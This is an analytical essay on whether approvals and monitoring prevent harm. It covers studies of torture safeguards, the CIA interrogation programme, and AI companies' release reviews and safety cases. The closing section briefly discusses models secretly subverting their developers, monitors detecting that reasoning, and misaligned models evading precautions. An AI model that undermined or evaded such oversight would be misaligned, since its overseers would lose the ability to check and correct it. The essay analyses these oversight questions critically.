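His example was Georgia. From late 2004 until 2006, staff from its Public Defender's Office visited every police station in the capital every few days, and torture by the police fell dramatically. Carver and Handley answered that the analysis did take quality into account, because weaker monitoring received a lower score. But no measure could score more than 2, so if a coder thought monthly visits were frequent enough for full marks, visits every few days could earn no more.

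Georgia's experience does not isolate the effect of intensive monitoring either, because the government was reforming its police at the same time and others were pressing for treaty ratification and a law against torture. Reports of abuse then came more from prisons, whose population had risen sharply. Some of the abuse may have moved there from police stations, or the prisons may have become worse because they were fuller.

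### Abuse below the threshold of torture

Carver and Handley counted torture but not other ill-treatment, partly to keep the research manageable. Petersen objected that the line between the two is blurred and that governments exploit this by classifying torture as a lesser offence. Interrogators can also switch to methods that leave no marks, such as sleep deprivation and threats. Petersen feared that Turkey's improvement, one of the study's successes, might partly reflect such a change.

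Carver and Handley replied that they had applied the United Nations definition of torture, whatever a government called its own conduct, and had not judged severity by visible marks. This answers the objection that governments could improve their scores by relabelling their conduct, but it does not address treatment that falls just short of the definition. If officers respond to a safeguard by stopping just short of torture, the torture score falls more than total harm does. Carver and Handley had first hoped to count all ill-treatment inflicted for a purpose, but most of their written sources did not separate it from other ill-treatment.

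Petersen also showed how coarse the score is. A country scores 3 if it has a few cases of especially severe torture spread across it, or if it has routine but less severe torture in half of it. A country's score can also stay the same when torture becomes less severe but spreads from one province to all the others.

There is good evidence that abuse moves elsewhere when safeguards tighten. In Turkey, stricter custody rules led some police to hold people unofficially. After British police began recording interrogations, suspects alleged that officers had obtained confessions in the car on the way to the station. The study tried to count torture in unofficial custody, but its researchers were probably less likely to learn what happened in a car than in a cell. It did not count force used against protesters, which non-governmental groups say increased in Turkey. Abuse that moved to where the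 study did not count it would make the safeguards look more effective than they were.

### When a poor safeguard is worse than none

Petersen was surprised that medical examinations did so well. He had seen examinations that lasted a few minutes, with police in the room or within earshot. Few detainees will report torture under those conditions, and the authorities can then present the doctor's report as proof that none occurred. He wrote that terrorism suspects in Spain could not speak to their appointed lawyer in detention and sometimes could not see the lawyer, whose only role was to witness the statement to the police. Petersen thought that safeguards like these could do harm by making an abusive system look respectable.

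Carver and Handley replied that they had allowed for quality. They gave a score of 0 if medical examinations were always compromised, for instance by the presence of police or by doctors who were not objective, the same score they gave if there were no examinations. They gave a 2 only if examinations were almost always independent, and a 1 for cases in between. The favourable result is therefore mainly evidence for independent, private examinations and offers little support for brief examinations by police doctors.

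But this scoring also means the study can't test Petersen's fear. A country where every examination is a sham scores 0, and so does a country with no examinations, so researchers can't tell from the data which is worse. They could find out by coding the two cases differently. The answer would also be useful outside police stations, since the CIA had medical staff monitor its interrogations.

### Does a camera change how police question suspects?

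A comparison of countries can't separate the effects of a safeguard from those of the government that introduced it, but an experiment can. Kassin and colleagues (2014), in *Does video recording alter the behavior of police during interrogation?*, tested recording with 61 investigators from the police department of a mid-sized American city. Each investigator inspected a staged crime scene and then questioned a man playing the suspect. Half of the suspects, chosen at random, had committed the mock crime.

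The researchers filmed every session but told only half of the investigators about the camera. The recordings showed what both groups did, so the researchers could compare investigators who knew they were being filmed with those who did not.

The officers who knew about the camera were less likely to use "minimisation", playing down the crime or offering excuses so that confessing seems to have few consequences. They were also somewhat less likely to use "maximisation", frightening the suspect by exaggerating the evidence or the consequences, though that difference was only marginally significant. The suspects did not know which officers had been told about the camera, and they thought the informed officers were trying less hard to get a confession. The informed officers were also better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

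This is good evidence that knowing about a camera can change an interrogation, because random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. The improvement in judgement should be treated more cautiously, because the researchers had not expected it and the groups were small. With about 30 officers in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

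The experiment measured the officers' tactics rather than harm to suspects. Minimisation is legal in the United States, and researchers worry about it mainly because it can lead innocent people to confess. Nobody in the study was at risk of torture, and the officers had no real crime to solve. They also had nowhere else to question the suspect, so the experiment could not show whether questioning would move to a car or a corridor.

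Evidence from real police stations is less controlled. In Carver and Handley's study, recording was associated with less torture, but few countries used it widely. In Indonesia, police and others said officers were more restrained when they were filmed. This agrees with the experiment but is only their impression. Kassin and colleagues (2025), in a review of research on false confessions, recommend filming all interviews and interrogations from start to finish with a neutral camera angle. They also recommend having a defence lawyer present when police question young people and vulnerable adults.

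A complete recording would give officers less chance to pressure a suspect before the camera starts, though it would still miss a conversation in the car. Someone who is free to object also needs to watch it. Carver and Handley asked both whether police had recorded interrogations and whether investigating authorities could obtain the recordings on request. If an agency films its interrogations but lets only its own managers watch them, the safeguard is closer to internal approval than to a visit from the detainee's lawyer.

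## Approvals and medical monitoring in the CIA interrogation programme

Between 2002 and 2008, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Two official reviews describe how the approvals worked. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) covers the period up to October 2003 and draws on more than 100 interviews. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) covers the whole programme. The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA records but did not interview CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way and the agency would not compel them to appear.

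### The chain of approval

At first, headquarters gave guidance and approvals case by case, in cables, emails or conversation, and interrogators did not have to sign anything. The director's guidelines of 28 January 2003 made the procedure formal. An enhanced technique now had to pass through these steps:

1. The team in the field, together with headquarters, judged that the detainee was withholding information, and sent headquarters a plan.
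2. Medical and psychological staff had to conclude that the technique was not expected to cause "severe physical or mental pain or suffering".
3. The director of the Counterterrorist Center had to find that the detainee was believed to know about threats to citizens, and that the technique was an appropriate way to get that information. The head of the centre's legal group had to agree.
4. The interrogators had to be trained and to sign a statement that they had read the guidelines and would comply with them.
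5. Medical and psychological staff had to be on site, and to suspend the interrogation if significant and prolonged injury or suffering was likely. Managers and lawyers at headquarters then decided whether it could resume.
6. The team had to keep a record of each session and cite the cable that gave approval.

The Justice Department did not check each plan. In August 2002, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, wrote that ten techniques would not violate the law against torture if the CIA used them on Abu Zubaydah, its first detainee. CIA lawyers later said the department had agreed that the same reasoning covered other detainees, but the document they relied on was undated and unsigned. The January 2003 guidelines listed 12 enhanced techniques, including two the department had not assessed.

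"Standard" techniques, such as isolation and up to 72 hours without sleep, needed advance approval only "whenever feasible". According to the Senate committee, staff routinely used such techniques without asking for approval.

The approval chain also relied on the director of the Counterterrorist Center, who had a stake in the plans he approved because he was responsible for the programme. In November 2002, a lawyer at the centre warned that the legal group would refuse to approve interrogators it had not vetted itself. The director, Jose Rodriguez, replied that this was "simply not your job". The vetting apparently never took place. The committee later identified several people in the programme whose records should have raised doubts, including some who had mistreated detainees before. In nearly all cases, the CIA had known about the problems before assigning these people.

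### Harm without approval

At least 17 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone enhanced interrogation techniques were subjected to some that headquarters had not authorised, according to the Senate committee. The true number may be higher, because one prison kept almost no detailed records in 2002.

Interrogators reported some of these failures in cables, and supervisors at headquarters sometimes recognised at the time that the incidents were improper, but they rarely took action against the people responsible. In the formula for a sign-off's net effect, these cases count as detected problems, few of which led to action.

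The best-known case involved Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the CIA suspected of planning the bombing of an American warship. In late 2002, an officer with no interrogation training threatened him with an unloaded handgun and a power drill. The officer had not asked headquarters, but he had permission from the head of the prison, who also took part. The officer told investigators he had not thought he needed to report the incident, because colleagues elsewhere had staged a mock execution and not reported it. Newly arrived officers heard about the threats and told headquarters in January 2003.

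Local permission can therefore make an unauthorised act feel authorised. Sign-offs also normally rely on headquarters to restrain risk-taking in the field, but here headquarters was pressing for harsher treatment. Interrogators at the prison had already concluded that al-Nashiri was cooperating and advised against resuming enhanced techniques without proof that he was lying. Officers at headquarters found it "inconceivable" that he had no more information to give, and sent the untrained officer to assess him.

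### Harm beyond the approval

Other harm came from techniques that interrogators used differently from how the Justice Department had approved them. The clearest example is the waterboard, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. The CIA had told the department that it would not repeat any technique a substantial number of times. The CIA Inspector General found that interrogators used the waterboard at least 83 times on Abu Zubaydah and at least 183 times on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks. They also used more water than the CIA had described.

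After these differences came to light, the Attorney General said orally in July 2003 that the CIA was still within the scope of the 2002 opinion. He had heard that interrogators had used the technique 119 times on one person, but the inspector general counted 183. Field officers needed written approval before they acted, but the agency did not obtain a signed update of the opinion that all those approvals relied on.

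Two reviews of the CIA's videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation provide a rough test of the reviewers. A CIA lawyer watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported no deviation from the Justice Department's guidance or from the written record. The inspector general's staff reviewed them in May 2003 and concluded that interrogators had not used the waterboard in the way the Justice Department's legal opinion described. They also found that 21 hours were missing from the tapes, including two waterboard sessions. The reviewers may have disagreed partly about how large a difference counts as a deviation, but the inspector general's staff, who were more independent, found problems that the CIA lawyer had not reported.

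### Harm that headquarters approved

A count of violations leaves out the harm done by following an approved plan. Ridha al-Najjar, whom the CIA had identified as a former bodyguard of Osama bin Laden, was the first person it held at a prison code-named COBALT. On 16 July 2002, headquarters suggested ways to put pressure on him. Ten days later, officers in the field, none of them trained in enhanced interrogation techniques, proposed a plan that included isolation, cold, loud noise and sleep deprivation. They thought they had a reasonable chance of "breaking" him. Headquarters approved the plan in early August.

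The approval banned music loud enough to damage al-Najjar's hearing and allowed worse food only if it was nutritious enough. But the July cable from headquarters gave no evidence that he was resisting questions, apart from a brief mention of "diminished returns" from recent interviews. On 21 September, interrogators described him as "clearly a broken man" and close to complete breakdown.

A visiting military lawyer later reported that staff had also left him hanging by his wrists for 22 hours a day on two consecutive days. The Senate committee's description of the plan does not include the hanging, so it may have gone beyond what headquarters approved. The proposal did include the isolation that interrogators blamed for his breakdown.

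The plan also affected people whom the approvers had not considered. The inspector general found that al-Najjar's treatment "became the model" for other detainees at COBALT. A single approval can set the standard for everyone who arrives later, and an organisation that reviews each plan separately can easily miss this. The CIA circulated one intelligence report from al-Najjar's detention and interrogation.

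### What the procedure did not cover

In November 2002, a detainee named Gul Rahman died at the CIA's COBALT detention site, probably of hypothermia. The officer in charge had ordered guards to chain him in a position that left him on a bare concrete floor, wearing only a sweatshirt. Headquarters had not approved Rahman's earlier interrogation in advance, and when it learned how harshly he had already been treated, it suggested that "enhanced measures" might be needed.

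More careful review of interrogation plans might not have saved Gul Rahman, because he died mainly because of how he was kept between interrogations. COBALT, the prison where he was held, had no guidelines for enhanced techniques before December 2002, and its manager was a junior officer on his first overseas posting with no experience of handling prisoners. Nobody at headquarters had clear responsibility for the prison. Tenet, the CIA's director, told investigators he was "not very familiar" with it, and the agency's general counsel had thought it was only a holding facility.

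Rahman's death led to new rules, but they set a low standard. The January 2003 guidelines on confinement required conditions that met basic health needs, and COBALT passed its first quarterly inspection under them. Before the guidelines appeared, and less than a month after the death, headquarters reviewers who knew that Rahman had died of cold approved plans to take away detainees' clothes in a building at about 7°C. Those conditions could have caused another death. The CIA's medical office warned in its draft guidelines of September 2003 that body temperature falls after more than two hours at 10°C.

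Visits by outsiders did not reliably solve the problem. A team from the Federal Bureau of Prisons was inspecting COBALT at about the time Rahman died. According to a CIA officer's email, its members had never seen so much sensory deprivation but did not think the detainees were being treated inhumanely. The team was helping the CIA train its guards, which may have made its members less inclined to object. The military lawyer who had seen the prison earlier that month was more worried, and recommended warning his commanders before their staff took any part in al-Najjar's interrogation.

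Another detainee died in June 2003 at a base in Afghanistan, after the guidelines had come into force. A CIA contractor had allegedly beaten him during questioning. Neither the contractor nor his supervisor had training or permission to conduct interrogations, and the base was outside the Counterterrorist Center's programme. There is no sign that stricter rules inside the programme had moved the abuse there, but the case shows that a sign-off can do little where staff do not see themselves as bound by it.

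### What the approvers knew

The Senate committee found that the Justice Department's lawyers relied on the CIA's account of the facts without independently verifying it. In their August 2002 opinion, the lawyers wrote that their advice might no longer apply if the facts changed. But the CIA rarely told the department when it found that information it had provided was incorrect.

One of those facts, which the committee called inaccurate, was that interrogators were "certain" Abu Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks. As in a primed double check, the lawyers could reason carefully and still approve something different from what happened.

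The evidence on safety was similarly weak, because it came largely from courses that teach American military personnel to resist interrogation. The CIA told the lawyers that the Air Force had trained 26,829 students between 1992 and 2001, and that 4.3 per cent of them had contact with psychology services. Of those, 3.2 per cent left the course for psychological reasons, or about 0.14 per cent of all students. But students knew that the exercise would end and that their instructors did not mean to harm them. Those who were waterboarded, in Navy training, usually underwent it once and never more than twice, so their experience is little evidence of how it affects a prisoner who undergoes it dozens of times.

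Approvers at headquarters also worked from poor information. During one waterboard session, Abu Zubaydah became "completely unresponsive". Medical and legal staff discussed this in emails, but the cables about his interrogation did not mention it. Some interrogators also told the CIA Inspector General that headquarters judged detainees to be withholding information based on what they ought to know, rather than evidence of what they knew.

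### Doctors as a legal safeguard

Medical staff were part of the procedure, and the Justice Department also relied on their presence to argue that the techniques were legal. The department read the American law against torture as covering only interrogators who intended to cause severe pain or suffering. Its August 2002 opinion treated the constant presence of medically trained staff, who could stop the interrogation, as a sign that the interrogator had no such intention. A May 2005 opinion again treated close monitoring as support for the techniques' legality.

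Medical monitoring was therefore meant to protect detainees from injury and interrogators from prosecution. It could protect interrogators even if the medical staff never stopped an interrogation.

The medical office also had doubts about safety. Its chief told the CIA Inspector General that the agency had not consulted the office when it first weighed the risks. The office considered experience with the waterboard in military training "almost irrelevant" to how the CIA used it, and saw no reason in advance to believe that using it so often and so intensely was effective or medically safe. When the office drafted guidelines on the waterboard in 2003, it wrote that they rested on "very limited knowledge" from very few people.

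The lawyers and doctors also relied on each other. The lawyers cited medical supervision as a reason to expect no severe harm. The draft medical guidelines took their definition of mental harm from the lawyers, who counted only "prolonged" harm, such as harm lasting months or years. A psychologist who followed that definition could see a detainee in great distress and have no grounds to intervene. The guidelines remained a draft because a lawyer at the centre had advised that senior managers would need to approve anything more formal.

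Some of the people who assessed detainees had a direct conflict of interest. Two contract psychologists helped design the techniques, used them on detainees and then judged whether the detainees could withstand more. A cable from headquarters in January 2003 barred the person applying a technique from writing the official psychological assessment. That June, the CIA still sent the two men to assess Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom they had interrogated. A senior member of the medical office objected that no professional would trust their judgment.

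The CIA medical staff's ordinary duties also conflicted. The CIA Office of Medical Services' *Summary and Reflections of Chief of Medical Services on OMS Participation* (2018) describes how the office's doctors treated Abu Zubaydah for a gunshot wound and respiratory failure in 2002 and sent headquarters a medical update every 12 hours. The chief wrote the account because he thought the public picture of the programme was distorted, so it is partly a defence of his staff. But it shows that the office cared for patients whom the agency was keeping alive for questioning.

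In 2006, the American Medical Association decided that doctors must not monitor interrogations with the intention of intervening, because this makes them participants. However, a doctor who stays away cannot stop anyone from being hurt. Whether doctors should be present depends partly on what they do there. If they often end dangerous sessions, keeping them away could lead to deaths, but if they mostly treat injuries so that interrogation can continue, they may increase the total harm. The Senate committee describes one case in which staff treated a detainee's swelling so that interrogators could continue to keep him awake by making him stand. One case can't settle the question, and it would help more to know how often medical staff suspended sessions and how often headquarters let them resume.

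### The case for the procedure

The CIA Inspector General found that guidance was inadequate at first but "improved considerably" as the agency identified and addressed problems. At some prisons for the most important detainees, the review found few deviations from approved procedures, apart from the treatment of al-Nashiri, and staff generally documented their work well. The contrast with COBALT, where guidance and supervision were poor, suggests that attention from headquarters improved compliance.

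But the sites with few deviations included those where interrogators used the waterboard, so some of the worst recorded harm occurred at sites that did well on the process measure. The prisons also differed in their staff and number of detainees, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the approvals.

The CIA disputed much of the Senate study in a formal response in June 2013. It argued, among other things, that less detailed records were a sign of a more mature programme, because interrogators who had to submit plans in advance needed to report in detail only when they departed from them. This would be reasonable if reviewers could trust teams to report every departure, but without a record of each enhanced technique and its duration, nobody could check whether a team had followed its plan. The January 2003 guidelines required such records, and the committee noted that the CIA had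 never changed that rule.

Republican members of the committee also objected to the study, particularly its lack of interviews and its conclusion that the techniques had not produced valuable intelligence. Interviews might have explained why officials made their decisions, but they matter less for the count of 17 unauthorised cases, which is based on the CIA's own records. The inspector general conducted interviews, but the committee found that CIA staff had given his office inaccurate information. The evidence is strongest where the two reviews agree, as they do about the lack of guidance at COBALT.

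### Were later cases less harmful?

The most intensive recorded use of the waterboard came in March 2003, less than two months after the director signed the January guidelines that tightened approval. Interrogators used it on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times that month. This is some evidence against the idea that tighter approval reduced harm, although he may have been an exceptional case, since the CIA thought he knew more than almost anyone else.

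Harm fell in later years, mainly because the programme shrank. The CIA took in at least 113 detainees by the end of 2004 and only six more after that. It last used an enhanced interrogation technique in November 2007 and held nobody after April 2008. The Senate committee attributes the decline to press leaks, other countries' reluctance to host prisons, and legal and oversight concerns.

Some of that pressure came from reviewers. In mid-2004, the CIA suspended enhanced techniques after the inspector general recommended seeking an updated legal opinion. It suspended them again after Congress passed a law on detainee treatment in 2005 and the Supreme Court ruled on detainees' rights in 2006. These pauses applied to every detainee, whereas officials in the ordinary approval chain considered one detainee at a time.

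Physical changes probably helped as well. By April 2003, COBALT had space heaters and weekly medical checks, and in 2004 the CIA opened a replacement with proper heating. Heating protects prisoners from cold regardless of whether anyone has read their interrogation plans. The new rules may also have helped, because they required the quarterly inspections, but Rahman's death had already drawn headquarters' attention to the prison.

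The records are too poor to estimate how much each change contributed. A fair comparison would need the number of injuries per detainee before and after the guidelines, among detainees the CIA considered equally important. Reports of interrogations became less detailed over time, so later harm is more likely to be missing from the files. The evidence shows that the formal procedure failed to prevent serious harm, but not whether there would have been more harm without it.

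### Whether the techniques worked is a separate question

The Senate committee found that the CIA never properly evaluated how effective its enhanced techniques were at producing intelligence (finding 16). This finding does not address whether approvals and medical checks protected detainees. Those safeguards could have prevented injuries or failed to, whether or not the techniques produced useful information.

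According to the Senate committee, people who had helped to develop or manage the programme and contractors with a financial interest in continuing it carried out the internal assessments. Two senior officers from other parts of the agency called the programme a "success", although they concluded that a real test of the techniques would break federal rules on human experimentation. In 2005, the CIA asked two outsiders for a broader review, but one of them acknowledged relying heavily on the centre's staff for information. Neither review checked whether the intelligence credited to the techniques was available from other sources.

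The missing evaluation weakened the approval process in one way. Before agreeing to a plan, the centre's director had to conclude that the technique was an appropriate way to get the information, but he had little basis for that judgment without a sound evaluation.

The CIA could have studied its safeguards without experimenting on anyone, by comparing each approved plan with the tapes, counting the departures and recording every time medical staff intervened. Before the CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, its inspector general did a small study of this kind by reviewing them, and quickly found problems.

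### Current rules in the United States and Britain

President Obama issued an executive order in January 2009 that limited CIA interrogations to the methods in the Army Field Manual. Congress wrote this limit into law in 2015, so a president can no longer remove it without Congress.

The 2006 manual prohibits some acts, including waterboarding and mock executions, and no commander can approve them. Among the permitted methods, the "good cop, bad cop" routine and any plan in which interrogators pretend to come from another country need approval from an officer of at least colonel's rank. The most restricted method is separation, which keeps a detainee apart from other detainees. The regional commander must authorise its use, and a general or admiral must approve each plan. Separation may initially last no more than 30 days, and an extension needs further legal review and approval.

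The manual leaves less to the approver's judgment than the CIA's procedure did because it bans the worst options. In the hierarchy of controls, a ban that people obey ranks well above a general's approval, which also comes from within the chain of command.

Britain's Principles on detainees, in force since January 2020, mainly cover people held by other countries. They apply when British intelligence or military staff want to question such a person or exchange intelligence about them. Staff may not proceed if they know or believe that torture will take place. If there is a real risk of torture, the presumption is that they will not proceed, and they must consult ministers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of the agencies, checks whether staff follow the rules.

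Neither country seems to have measured how its rules affect the amount of abuse. A before-and-after study of the 2015 American law would have little data, since by then the CIA had held no detainees for seven years. In Britain, the Commissioner can establish whether staff consulted a minister, but the harm may happen in a foreign cell that no British official visits. A more informative check would follow a sample of detainees from both approved and refused requests and try to learn how they were treated, through lawyers, families or medical examinations.

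## What AI release reviews require, and how far experts trust them

AI companies mostly write their own rules for release reviews. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 policies cover accountability and explain how the company may update them, but the details differ.

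### What sets off a review

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety requirements on what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so the company must have safeguards in place during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels for severe risks. When a model reaches one, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

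Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also follows a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. A release between reports needs its own published analysis only if the company judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approves relevant development and release decisions based on these assessments.

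Capability levels are useful only if a company can tell when its models have reached them. Anthropic meets its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old rate. For example, if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

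In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The company wants the threshold to mark the point where AI systems dramatically speed up the development of their successors, but admits that this point has been hard to define in practice.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In a document dated the day before, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But some duties in the policy apply only when a particular model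 crosses the threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those duties now apply.

### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that staff's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear whether the group considers every decision.

At Anthropic, staff draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, only after deciding. But the board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors'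 models are already dangerous.

Google DeepMind's rule is the closest to a sign-off that reviewers can refuse. As Google DeepMind (2025) described it, the company makes a model generally available only if a "corporate governance body" reviews the safety case and approves. The reviewers still belong to the company that wants to release the model. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section of the April 2026 version "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

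| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A "High" or "Critical" capability level, and each move to internal or public use | The regular Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model | A critical capability level |
| What do staff submit? | Reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report and colleagues' criticism of it | A safety case |
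| Who reviews? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, and sometimes outsiders | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, whose decision the board may reverse | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The governance body must approve general release |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, with a review before it begins | Yes, with fuller public reporting for unusually risky models | Large internal rollouts, at certain capability levels |

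### Models that stay inside the company

A model can cause harm before its public release, for instance when employees let it write software or run experiments. Companies have therefore extended their reviews to internal use. Google DeepMind began requiring safety cases for some large internal rollouts in September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, after first reviewing the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the company's review before internal deployment.

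Outsiders may learn about a risky internal model only after staff have started using it. If Anthropic decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The documents that companies write to comply with the law can also be narrower than their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, applies to internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's equivalent document has no binding rules on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic's promises about internal use depend mainly on a policy that its own board can change.

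### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed that unconditional commitment.

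Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This would be a case of the displacement described earlier for sign-offs, because a rival would release an equally dangerous model and cause the harm that the pause had prevented.

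Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a rival has a similar model with weak safeguards, which may be the most common situation in a close race.

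A similar clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The displacement argument is reasonable when a rival would cause the same harm, but two companies could each cite the other as a reason to continue, and neither can easily prove what the other would have done. Anthropic's requirement that its board and trust approve this argument is therefore useful, though both depend on the company for much of their information.

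Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still choose to pause. HuffPost Greece (*Anthropic*) later reported that the company had postponed the initial training of its next models from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay shows that a company may pause without a binding pledge, but the old pledge might have required a longer or earlier delay.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were small, but frequent revision makes the policy harder to evaluate, because if reviewers found unacceptable risk less often after a revision, researchers would have to work out whether the models had become safer or the standard had changed.

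### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits information important for judging the risk. The trust can also request an outside review. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have made their decision. The company hopes to complete outside reviews earlier in future.

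In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research part of Anthropic's February report. METR also prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along similar lines. Outside criticism can therefore improve the company's written case, but this review covered models that Anthropic had already put into use.

Closer access might let reviewers find problems that a company's report leaves out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. This is closer to an independent double check than a review that starts from the company's report.

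OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data and unfinished models, and speak to the researchers responsible. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

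thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders employee-level access. None of these arrangements appears to let the assessors block a release.

Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own policy. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An earlier internal check found that one set of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The missing techniques seem more worrying than the delay, because weak tests may make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

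### What laws and public agreements add

Governments have turned parts of these company policies into law. GovAI reports that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's requirements for these models.

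New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own rules, the audits will provide another measure of process rather than of harm.

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its new assessments. Anthropic had promised before signing that it would bring in outside evaluators, so the accord can't be the only reason for that change.

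Further rules may follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his support suggests that at least one developer thinks it could operate under such rules, but it isn't evidence that they would reduce harm.

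### How a safety case works

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case states a conclusion, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim instead of judging a long list of test results.

Apollo's work at OpenAI gives an idea of what such claims look like. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and has divided the question into four claims:

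- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, monitors could detect that reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. If the last one is false, a lack of detected attempts is much weaker evidence that no model has tried.

A long argument can also make its conclusion seem more certain than it is. Anthropic's August 2026 report makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If a conclusion depended on all eight claims, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be about 66 per cent.

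A safety case can reduce this problem by including a second line of defence. Anthropic claims that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is very unlikely, and that its other precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way. If the chance of such a flaw were 5 per cent and the chance that the precautions failed were 40 per cent, the combined risk would be 2 per cent. The true risk could be higher, because a badly misaligned model might also be better at evading the precautions.

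In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a training run could continue. The sign-off would then come before the company has a finished model it wants to sell. It would also cover harm during training, when a model may already be able to act through software tools. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought the proposal would be a large improvement on existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was unsure it would be enough. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

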